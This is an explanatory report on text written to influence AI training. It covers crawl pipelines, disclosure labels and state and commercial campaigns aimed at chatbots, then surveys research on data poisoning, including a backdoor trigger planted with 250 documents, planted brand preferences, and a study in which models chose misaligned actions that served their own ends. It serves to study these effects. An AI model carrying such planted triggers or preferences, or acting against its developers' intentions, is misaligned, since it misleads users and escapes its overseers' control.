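# Provenance and disclosure rules for content written to influence AI training

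## What is text aimed at AI training, and why might it need a label?

Text aimed at AI training is text that someone publishes or supplies at least partly to change what AI models trained on it say or do. These models are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn most of what they can say from a training corpus, a collection of up to billions of documents. Much of that corpus comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, and governments, companies, campaigners and individual writers have begun to write with that in mind. Newspaper readers can expect a paid article to name its sponsor at the top, but chatbot users get no such label for the texts that shaped an answer. The subject here is whether the writers of those texts should have to provide one.

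### From web page to training corpus

A web page, such as a carmaker's article on why its cars are safer than a rival's, usually starts its way into a model through a crawl, an automated copy of many web pages. The nonprofit Common Crawl releases one every month with roughly 2 billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit of that archive by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The crawler saves the page's raw code but does not run JavaScript, which many sites use to load their text after the page opens. An article that loads this way is archived without its text. DFRLab found that several sites belonging to Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, had accidentally kept their articles out of the archive by loading them this way.

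Few model developers publish how they process crawled web pages into training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for each step. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents, many of them repeat captures of the same page. A program first converted each page to plain text and discarded menus, adverts and code. Filters then removed pages from blocked addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases, and pages not in English. After filtering, 38.8 billion documents remained.

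Deduplication removed far more documents than a layman might expect. Removing exact copies brought the total down to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as one article that several sites carry under different headers, brought it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one occurrence of each, and left 9.7 billion documents. A classifier then scored these for quality, and the developers chose how much to take from each topic and quality level, sometimes using the better documents more than once. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's learning, used 3.15 billion web documents, which made up about three quarters of its text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant.

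Other published pipelines look much the same. *FLUX* (2026) describes their core design as largely homogeneous. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports adding a filter for adverts and boilerplate left behind by extraction. The large commercial developers may do things differently.

No step in this sequence checks who paid for a page. Most pipelines also do not keep the details that might help. A comparison in *CORTEX* (2026) shows that four well-known ones (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) do not extract metadata, meaning structured information about a page such as its publication date. So if the carmaker puts its sponsorship notice in the metadata or the footer, pipelines will tend to remove the notice and keep the article.

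How likely is a given piece of text to get that far? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for one case, a comment that an outsider posts on someone else's page. They simulated the postings on archived pages and multiplied three probabilities:

- the page has a comment section (3.4%);
- the comment survives text extraction (71.9%);
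- the page then passes the filters (5.5%).

The product is about 0.13%, which is small but about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. Someone who owns the website does not face the first hurdle.

A text's presence in a crawl does not prove that a particular model trained on it. DFRLab counted nearly 10,000 archived pages from one Russian propaganda site and could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model to reproduce any of them. That failure is weak evidence either way, because a model can train on a text without being able to recite it.

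### Training and retrieval

The carmaker's article can also reach a chatbot's user more directly through retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches web pages while it answers, without changing the model. OpenAI's GPTBot crawler collects pages that may go into training, and a separate crawler, OAI-SearchBot, collects pages for ChatGPT's search features. A site owner can refuse either one in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. If the owner allows both, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes, so a page written for search can end up in training without anyone having planned it.

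When a chatbot retrieves a web page to answer a question, it can link to the page, and the user can open it and read any label it carries. If the site turns out to be a propaganda outlet, the developer can blacklist the domain so that its pages no longer appear in answers. In pretraining, by contrast, an article's words slightly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, as do the words of billions of other documents. The user later sees a fluent sentence with no source attached, and the developer can't simply remove one document's influence. DFRLab holds that only a full and very expensive retraining can undo it, which is probably too strong, since Graf and colleagues found that ordinary post-training weakens a preference planted in pretraining.

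Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *State media control influences large language models* that the influence of government-controlled media through training data "severs information and opinion from their source". Often the training data no longer shows the source. They searched an open Chinese-language dataset for documents that shared long passages with articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state, and only 12% of the matches were on a known government or news domain. The rest had spread to other sites before crawlers collected them.

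Researchers can sometimes trace a model's output back to the text it was trained on. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word overlaps between a model's output and its training data, provided the data is open. Even then, *Cite Pretrain* (2025) points out that the document that supports a statement may not be the one that influenced the model. In *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier gave nine open models extra training on a known set of articles, then tried to identify the article behind each answer. Their best method placed the right article among its top ten candidates about half the time. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots don't have the training data or the tools to search it.

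Much of the available evidence on attempts to influence chatbots concerns retrieval rather than training. Earlier investigations of the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin sites that publish in enormous volume, looked at pages that appeared in chatbots' search results. DFRLab's audit examined training, but the model it tested has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, and most Pravda articles were published later. A label that works for retrieval may fail for training, or vice versa, so the sections below note which one each finding concerns.

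### What the definition takes in

Under this definition, the writer must want models to change, even if only as one aim among several, and must expect training to cause the change. The word "supplied" covers documents that never appear on the web, such as a set that a researcher generates and gives to a developer. The definition does not require falsehood, payment or secrecy.

This definition covers some respectable writing. The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, advises writers to treat AIs as part of their audience and try to teach or persuade them. In a longer extract at HeraldNet, he explains that more and more people will get their information from these models, so persuading the models even slightly "boosts your influence". Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* distinguishes three things people mean by writing for AIs. Some want to pass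 on what they know, some present arguments in the hope that models will come to believe them, and others want to reveal enough of themselves in their writing for a later system to imitate or even recreate them. All of this fits the definition, which identifies the subject but does not settle who should have to label anything.

Ordinary persuasion is aimed at people, but it also changes models. Waight and colleagues think that state media has influenced models "indirect[ly] and unintentional[ly]" so far. They compare the mechanism to data poisoning, except that no one has to intend it. A state newspaper's article for its own citizens therefore falls outside the definition, even if it shifts a model as much as an article written to influence it. Any rule that depends on intent will have this problem, because two identical pages can be written for different purposes. One page can also have two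 purposes, as with Cowen's column, which people read too.

Search optimisation aims to make content easy to find. Its newer form, generative engine optimisation, means writing or formatting web content so that AI systems will cite or repeat it. It mostly concerns retrieval, but it overlaps with text aimed at AI training when the writer also hopes to get the content into the training data, which is easy when the same crawl collects pages for both retrieval and training.

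AI-generated text is a different category, because the term describes how a text was made rather than what it is for. A rule on labelling AI-generated text would cover product descriptions that a shop had a chatbot draft with no intention of influencing training, but it would miss an essay that a philosopher wrote by hand with future models in mind. The two categories overlap when someone uses AI to mass-produce text for training, as the Pravda network appears to do. Disinformation researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a model whose developers filter Russian propaganda out of their data, describes its apparent aim as flooding training data rather than reaching human readers.

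Text aimed at AI training is hardest to distinguish from malicious data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in a training corpus. Graf and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. One wants to damage the model, for instance by making it answer certain phrases with gibberish. The other wants to reach the model's users by getting it to repeat particular claims or recommendations, which is also the aim of much text that nobody would call an attack. The "poison" they wrote for their experiments includes short passages that a marketing department could have written, recommending Citroen over Renault for rough roads or Boeing over Airbus for cargo. In their scenario, the passages were part of an attack because automated software posted them in bulk on other people's websites, which a filter that checks only the text cannot detect.

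### The analogy with sponsored content

Sponsored content, also called native advertising, is paid material in the style of the editorial content around it. The case for labelling it is that people weigh testimony partly by its source. An article praising a mattress carries weight partly because the reader takes it for a journalist's independent judgment. A reader who learns that the mattress company paid for it discounts the praise, perhaps slightly, perhaps entirely. The label supplies this missing fact without forbidding or correcting the message. Lawyers call a tie between endorser and seller a "material connection" if it could affect how much weight people give the endorsement.

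A chatbot's user may be missing the same kind of fact. If a model recommends Citroen because somebody planted praise of Citroen across the web, the user will probably take the recommendation as a fair summary of what is known. The stakes may also be higher. *Time* magazine has begun to sell adverts that only AI agents see, and Jonah Goodhart, whose company Mobian produces them, said in Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT." Goodhart has a product to sell, and it works through retrieval rather than training. *Time* puts a "sponsored content" notice naming the client at the top of each of these adverts, although no policy yet requires one.

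Native advertising may be more likely than banner adverts to reach training data, because it sits in the body of the article, which extraction tools are designed to keep. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million slots for automated banner adverts on archived pages and found no text adverts, because these adverts load separately from the page. They did not study native advertising, so its survival rate is unknown, but DFRLab did get Llama 3.1 to reproduce a Chinese state broadcaster's press release almost word for word.

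The comparison is weaker when the first reader is a machine. A person who sees the word "sponsored" discounts what follows, but training a model on a page with that word at the top is not guaranteed to have a similar effect. The blogger Sean Goedecke, discussing attempts to influence AIs by flattering them, argues that models do not consciously decide what to take from their training data, and that a view's influence depends on how well the data represents it. Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines*, which is about retrieval, concludes that disclosure "has to function as data, not just a label". The system would have to recognise the material as commercial, keep that status attached during processing and pass it on to the user, and no settled standard requires any of this.

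Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, which could remove a label but keep the message it was attached to. When Graf and colleagues tried such rewriting, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of documents. In a separate test, a code word planted beside harmful content survived in 7%. Nobody has run that test on a sponsorship notice, which might survive more often than a code word because it is ordinary English.

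The person the label should protect never sees the page. In a magazine, the notice appears alongside the advert, but human readers "have no idea" that *Time*'s pages for machines exist, according to a critic quoted in MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*. Training separates readers from the page even further, since months may pass between its publication and the model's answer. A notice on the page might be more useful to others, such as a developer choosing what to filter or a researcher auditing a corpus. That would be a different reason for labelling from the one behind labels on sponsored content.

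The writer may also have no sponsor. The essayist Gwern would pay to have his website in training corpora. Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era* (2026) quotes the philosopher Craig Warmke, who cannot understand academics who would rather have a $100 cheque than influence over widely used models. In the discussion below that post, Richard Chappell says he is glad to have models train on his work for the same reason he wants people to read it: it might help them think better. A label on such work would have no hidden payment to reveal. It could say only that the author hopes to persuade, which is true of most argument. Another commenter, Andrew Richmond, doubts that one author's text makes much difference to a model unless many other people discuss it. A rule that copied the payment test from advertising would not cover any of these writers. It would also miss an unpaid campaigner who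 published the same argument on ten thousand pages under invented names, unless the rule had another trigger, such as concealment or scale.

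## Who is writing for AI systems, and what do they disclose?

The fullest records of paid writing for AI systems are in a public register at the US Department of Justice. Firms that try to influence the American public for a foreign government must file their contracts and publications there, and two firms working for Israel have done so since 2025. Most other writers don't have to file such records, and some actively try to stay hidden.

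### Clock Tower X and its websites

Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered on 18 September 2025 for a contract worth $6 million to the end of that year, Sludge (2025) reported. The Israeli government is the client and pays through the advertising group Havas. The contract included a promise of "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank. Much of the contract was typical of digital campaigns. At least 80% of the content had to suit Gen Z audiences on platforms such as TikTok, with a target of 50 million impressions a month.

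In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Parscale has since acknowledged using websites to influence search engines and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He called it "ethical and critical" to get accurate information into AI systems because they affect what the public understands.

The journalist Jack Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, found a December filing that raised the contract's price to $9 million. By March 2026 Havas had paid the firm $15 million, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). The contract update that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 7 June lists another $4.5 million a month from April to October, all under "Digital Advertising". Those seven months add $31.5 million, which brings the total to $46.5 million, the same figure given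 in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*.

Much of this money paid for things other than the websites. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* traced $13 million that Parscale passed on to other companies. About $6 million went to SparkFire, an AI company that ran a mass texting campaign, and just under $5 million went to a firm for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. The published figures do not show how much went to the websites, but it may be a small share because text is cheap to produce.

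Each website has its own name and subject. Paxpoint covers Israel's pursuit of peace, Econora covers trade with the United States, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. The Guardian counted seven sites, Axios nine and the Washington Examiner 11. The counts differ partly because the network grew, since one of the Examiner's 11, Truth About Iran, was new. Shaw (2026), in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, describes a stream of articles from the network within days of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February. Some argued that Iranians had "celebrated" the strikes.

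The network has published hundreds of posts, but most of its sites average only a few hundred unique visitors a month. The Quincy Institute takes this as a sign that people are not the main audience. The low traffic is consistent with the contract and Parscale's own account, though it would prove little by itself because many websites have few readers.

It is less clear whether the target is training or retrieval. Responsible Statecraft read the contract as a plan to influence models through the web text they train on. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew supplies the optimisation software, described only retrieval. In Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, he called it a "misconception" that anyone can persuade AI systems directly, and said the work makes a client's facts more likely to turn up when someone asks a question. The pages may still end up in training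 data, since the Guardian found the network's seven sites 294 times in Common Crawl's July 2026 index.

A Paxpoint article about Hezbollah that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 2 June carries a statement that the firm distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel". The statement appears after the article's conclusion, the site's slogan ("Showcasing Israel's Pursuit of Peace & Coexistence") and a copyright line. Poulson and the Washington Examiner found the same statement on every site they examined.

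Parscale told the Examiner, "You didn't 'uncover' anything", and he has a point. The client, the contract and the aim are all public, and so are copies of the articles, which had reached number 170 in the U.S. Department of Justice's register by 2 August 2026. But few readers consult that register, and the disclosure on the page names the sponsor without mentioning chatbots. The Intercept explains that to see the disclosure, a chatbot's user would have to ask for sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom. Drop Site found, however, that some chatbots do mention the sponsor.

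The texting campaign was less open. According to the Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front*, a paper on Israeli influence spending, Americans received texts from unknown numbers in the names of Friends for Peace and Partners in Peace. Some linked to Clock Tower X's websites and videos. A lawyer who specialises in foreign-agent rules told Responsible Statecraft that the texts should have carried a disclaimer too.

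### The Hanover Institute

The second firm, a New York production company called Piro, made a website for the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an independent research body. The site is red, white and blue and publishes reports with footnotes, charts and methodology sections. An analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, called it "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank" in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). The Guardian found no physical address, no named staff and apparently no legal entity of that name anywhere.

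The Guardian called the institute fake and 404 Media called it synthetic, but both also reported that it disclosed its sponsor. Piro had registered as an agent for Israel two months before the site began publishing. The sequence in 2026 was as follows:

- **30 April:** Havas issues Piro a $900,000 work order for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot". The largest item is $400,000 for video production. Nothing in the order refers to AI or to a research institute.
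- **2 June:** Piro registers as a foreign agent. On the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), it names its client as the Israel Government Advertising Agency, known as LaPam. An accompanying form describes the work as "strategic communications and media relations services".
- **20 June:** Piro files a second invoice, for $100,000 covering two months.
- **22 July:** Hai Tran registers as Piro's subcontractor and gives his position as "digital strategist". Tran founded Res, a company that helps businesses get chatbots to cite them.
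- **6 August:** The institute's website begins publishing.
- **7 August:** Piro starts filing copies of the reports with the Department of Justice. They already carry a sponsor statement.
- **14 August:** The first news report on the site appears, and publication stops.
- **By 26 August:** The site has a new page about its funding.

The institute therefore named its sponsor on the page no later than the day after launch. In the filed copy of the Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), however, the disclosure statement comes after the conclusion, a set of frequently asked questions, the bibliography, links to other reports and a menu. Above the statement, the page describes an institute that "publishes what the evidence shows" and takes no policy positions. The statement is accurate. It names Piro, Havas's German company and LaPam, and refers readers to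 the Department of Justice.

The funding page is harder to defend. The institute acknowledges there that an earlier version said it had no external funding, and adds that "that was true when it was written". Israel had commissioned Piro's work in April, so the denial could have been true only if it was written before then, or if the institute did not count its sponsor's money as external. Either way, the site once carried a denial that its footer contradicts.

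The Rothschild report is dated 7 July, with an update on 6 August, and links to other reports dated June. But according to the Guardian's analysis, all 124 reports were published between 6 and 14 August. Piro may have drafted them earlier or backdated them; either way, the dates make a new site look established.

The 124 reports came to more than 560,000 words, almost 354,000 of them published on 12 and 13 August. AI probably wrote most of the reports. For *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media ran three articles through the detection tool Pangram, which classed the text of all three as entirely AI-written. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 through GPTZero, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Such tools make mistakes, but the pace of publication also suggests that AI wrote the reports.

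Much of the content is slanted more by selection and repetition than by crude falsehood. The Rothschild report describes a test in which ChatGPT rejected an antisemitic conspiracy theory in all 20 versions of the question, while 56% of the relevant posts in Reddit's search results affirmed it. Another report contradicts a claim that Israel's prime minister has made about foreign funding of universities. The Guardian counted 20 reports that respond to accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court has ruled on them, and found one study of antisemitic Facebook comments cited 454 times across 88 reports, some about subjects such as land registration. Many of these sentences could pass a fact-check, and a reader who knew the sponsor would understand why the same caveats keep recurring.

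Hanover argues on its about page that its researchers should go unnamed because the subject attracts harassment and findings should stand on their sources. For accountability, it points to the registrant's name at the foot of every page. The argument is serious, and many respectable institutions publish without bylines, but it depends on readers seeing the registrant's name.

Piro's paperwork does not say that the firm was writing for AI systems. The closest description 404 Media quotes is "factual, source-supported informational materials" for the American public. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm's job was to put accurate facts on the public record and counter misinformation. Other evidence strongly suggests that AI systems were an intended audience. All but one of the headlines open with a question like one a person might type into a chatbot. The site at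 first carried a guide file for AI systems that described Res instead of the institute, evidently left over from Res's own platform. Piro also sells a service for influencing chatbots.

All of that points mainly to retrieval. Nick Cleveland-Stout, the Quincy Institute researcher who has followed both firms, told the Guardian that training data was the more consequential target, because a model repeating what it learned "won't even cite the sources". He may be right about the consequences, but his comment does not show what Piro intended. The site appeared too late for Common Crawl's July release.

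Even a careful reader of these labels would see only part of the campaign. Havas's American subsidiary used to report what it received for Israeli work, but it ended its registration in October 2025. The group's German company now pays American contractors directly. According to the Guardian, that company has no duty to file because the law treats it as the foreign client. The Guardian had to combine the filings of five firms to see the campaign's outline. More sites may follow. *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) reported another in September.

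### Covert networks

Russia's best-known effort is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted 182 domains in the network and estimated that it publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, or nearly 10,000 a day, compared with about 14 a day for the Hanover Institute. Most of the Pravda network's articles repeat material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels. In 2024 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, linked the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

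These sites carry no sponsor statement, and the network's budget is unknown. Its operator has not published a contract promising to influence chatbots. The American Sunlight Project inferred that aim from the volume of text and how poorly the sites serve human readers. The inference is plausible and fits DFRLab's finding that Common Crawl contains Pravda pages, but an operator that copies articles automatically might also just want volume. Intent is much easier to establish for Clock Tower X, which wrote it into a contract, than for a covert network, though the covert network would be a more obvious target for a disclosure rule.

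Covert publishers can also gain trust by imitating a familiar format. In October 2026, the cybersecurity news outlet CyberScoop reported on sites styled as local news in 14 US states (*The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*). Readers and models are likely to give more weight to a local newspaper than to a foreign ministry.

### The optimisation trade

The firms in the Israeli campaign also sell to ordinary businesses, and Gizmodo notes that Israel is not the only user of generative engine optimisation. Res advertises a platform that helps companies "get cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude, and Gemini". Market Brew sells software that predicts how search engines and AI systems will rank a page. Piro calls its version AI Story Optimization. Rosenberg's pitch on LinkedIn was that more purchases now begin with a question to a chatbot, and that if the models don't understand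 a company's story, "they'll tell someone else's".

Such agencies offer roughly two services: an audit and new text to fill the gaps. Piro says it maps what models read about a brand, including forum threads, video transcripts, product reviews and publishers' pages, and scores each source by its influence on the models' answers. It also promises to write "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility" and to publish it on the client's own site or on "trusted third-party properties we build".

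When a mattress company publishes an article on its own website, readers can see from the address whose article it is, and a chatbot that cites the page passes that information on. When the praise appears on a third-party property that the agency built, readers may take it for an outsider's view. None of the sales material that the Guardian and 404 Media quote mentions a label for such pages. Piro's work for Israel carries a label because foreign-agent law requires one, but that law would not apply to work for a domestic mattress company.

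Disclosure elsewhere in the trade is uneven. *Time* labels its adverts aimed at AI agents, but there is no reliable count of how many paid pieces are labelled. Such a count would be hard to make because an effective unlabelled piece looks like independent writing.

Retrieval suits this trade better than training does. A company that pays to appear in answers about mattresses wants results within weeks, and it can check whether a chatbot cites its pages. Influencing a model through its training is slower and harder to bill for. Piro nonetheless describes two audiences for the same text: "the engine that recommends you, and the person who believes it".

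### Writers with their own cause

Aaron Silverbook has been open about wanting models to train on his text. His project is to generate about 5,000 novels in which AI behaves well and things turn out happily. It responds to a worry among some AI safety researchers that models may learn to act treacherously because so much of their training data includes science fiction about treacherous machines. In 2025 the blog Astral Codex Ten awarded him $5,000 for computing costs. The announcement disclosed his name, the sum and the purpose, and acknowledged that the problem of getting the novels into training corpora was still unsolved.

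Silverbook's announcement is as open as anyone could ask, but someone who came across a single novel in a corpus would learn its purpose only if the file itself explained it. Clock Tower X has the same gap, since its filings contain more disclosure than its pages do. Unlike Clock Tower X, Silverbook has no commercial or political client whose interest a reader would need to discount.

Other writers want to make models worse. Some are protesting against companies that take their work without permission, and others against AI in general. Nepenthes, a free program that an anonymous programmer released in January 2025, feeds machine-made nonsense to crawlers that ignore a website's instructions. The programmer hoped to harm models that train on the output, Ars Technica reported that month. The program's documentation warns that the software is deliberately malicious.

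Here the purpose is public, but the text has to stay unmarked because a notice would let a crawler discard the nonsense. That would defeat the protest, though it would also make the crawler go away, which many site owners want. These writers promote no product or opinion to the model's users, so a label naming a sponsor would add little information. A label stating the purpose would be more useful, but these writers have the strongest reason to refuse it.

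The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Payment | Openness | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X | Israeli government; $46.5 million for a campaign that also includes texting and adverts | Sponsor named at the foot of each page; aim stated only in filings and interviews | Retrieval, by its software supplier's account; pages also appear in a crawl used for training |
| Hanover Institute | Israeli government; $1 million across two work orders, including video | Sponsor named at the foot of each page and in filings; AI audience not declared | Probably retrieval, possibly training |
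| Pravda network | Unknown | Sponsor and aim both concealed | Probably both |
| Generative engine optimisation | Companies and other clients | Uneven; clear on a client's own site, often unclear elsewhere | Mainly retrieval |
| Silverbook's novels | $5,000 grant | Author, funder and aim announced publicly | Training |
| Nepenthes | No known sponsor | Aim announced publicly; the text itself unmarked | Training |

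## Does such writing change what models say?

Clock Tower X's contract promised results in chatbots' answers, but such results are harder to deliver through training than to promise. The text has to enter a training corpus, change the model trained on it, and keep its effect through post-training. Researchers have tested each step, mostly in isolation. They have found propaganda in training data and shown that small amounts of text can change a model, although post-training often weakens the change. Text can also influence answers more directly when a chatbot retrieves it, and this effect is clearest on subjects that few other people write about.

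### Does the text get in?

Some of this writing does change what models say. DFRLab found only 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in all of Common Crawl in November 2024, and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been in one monthly release of 2 billion items, they would have made up only one item in 50,000. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it counted pages and did not measure answers.

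The number of pages archived from a site was a poor guide to what a model had learned from it. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether it could continue them. The model gave an almost word-for-word continuation of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons work in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks this is likely because Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023. Reliable Russian News, a propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, left no trace in the model. Meta's filters may have removed it before training.

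Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington measured how often text extraction and filtering remove comments left on other people's pages, the case behind the 0.13% estimate given earlier. They scanned 181,857 archived pages for comment sections and replaced real comments in the saved copies with their own text, so nothing went onto a live site. Filtering removed far more of these comments than text extraction did. Of the pages, 28.8% passed rules about length, repetition and similar features, 40.4% of those passed language checks, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier, which leaves 5.5%.

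The filters removed most pages for reasons that had little to do with the planted words. They judge whole pages, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The comparison with Wikipedia, which makes up a smaller share of the corpus, assumes that someone posts on every page that has a comment section. Such pages are 3.4% of the total, or about 68 million in a crawl of 2 billion. Many sites also block automated posting in ways that an archived copy doesn't show, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than the one set tested here.

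Governments can get text into training data through their own news sites. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, an open corpus of filtered Common Crawl pages, for state media websites. They found 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing copies repeated across crawls. They counted both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets under government editorial control, such as RT. Together these supply only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but the controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

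Much of the recent jump happened because independent outlets' page counts fell several-fold from late 2024 as publishers barred crawlers. Controlled outlets' page counts changed far less. The percentages depend on which outlets count as controlled. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, and Voice of America's parent agency moved from independent to controlled that year. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

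State media make up a much larger share of the text in languages with little writing online, including 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. A high share does not always mean government control, since the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from independent broadcasters.

For Chinese, the same count gives 0.2%. Waight and colleagues searched another open corpus for the state's wording instead of its websites and matched 1.64% of Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The two results may well be compatible, since only 12% of those matches were on known government or news domains, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. If so, counting state websites misses most of the state's text. Among documents that mention Chinese political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24%.

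Commercial developers keep their training data private, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of Chinese state-coordinated media in the models. They chose 20-word phrases typical of that media and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Commercial training data has therefore probably included some of this material or copies of it.

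### Does it change the model?

DFRLab and Graf and colleagues both cite a figure of 250 documents from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents where gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, but not with 100, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but this did not weaken the effect.

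This experiment tested planted triggers, and general opinions probably behave differently. An invented trigger phrase has no other meaning in the corpus, so no other text contradicts the planted documents, whereas a claim that Citroen is better than Renault competes with everything else people have written about the two. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive realistic post-training, or whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

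Graf and colleagues did test opinions, by training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text plus short passages that favoured one company over a rival. They then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table gives the rise in that score, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained without the planted passages.

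| Parameters | 0.001% planted text, before post-training | 0.001%, after | 0.1% planted text, before post-training | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Every model shifted towards the promoted company before post-training, but the two largest kept little of the shift afterwards. These results come from passages formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily catch. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, so that the passages looked more like ordinary web writing, the effect on the largest model disappeared after post-training.

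For the largest model, 0.001% of the training text is about 520,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Souly's 250 documents, which planted a reliable trigger, contained about 420,000. A roughly similar amount of text moved a preference by 11 points before post-training and by about 2 afterwards. Commercial models are far larger than any of these and go through more elaborate post-training, so it would be rash to assume the trend holds for them.

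Adding much more of such writing to the training text can have effects that last through post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them what an AI should do in situations such as designing its own successor. Each question offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers' intentions. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When the researchers added synthetic documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, the figure fell to 9%.

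They had written those documents around the same scenarios as the questions, which might have made the test too easy. But on a second set of questions, for which they wrote no documents, the figure still fell from 40% to 6%. The difference also persisted after post-training. When given a standard instruction to behave as a good assistant, the model that had seen the added documents chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

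Documents about misbehaving AIs had less effect than those about well-behaved ones, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and leaving it unchanged on the second. After post-training, the model that had read them did better than the ordinary one. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, so the web's usual talk about AI seems to make models somewhat worse. That supports the worry behind Silverbook's novels, and the 9% result supports his remedy, at least for multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues did not show that a model acting on its own would behave as well as its answers suggest.

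This effect may have lasted when the preference for Citroen faded because more documents were used. Differences in post-training data are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since both teams took theirs from the collection made for Olmo 3. Tice and colleagues added about 7.5 million documents, ten times the largest share that Graf and colleagues tried and a thousand times the smallest. A developer can easily add that many to its own corpus, but an outsider would struggle to, since all the world's state media together supply less than 1% of English web pages.

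Waight and colleagues tested state media in a similar way. They further trained Llama 2 13B, a finished model trained on little Chinese text, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After training on 6,400 articles and a round of ordinary English post-training, the model was asked about China's government in Chinese, and its answer was more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democratic country.

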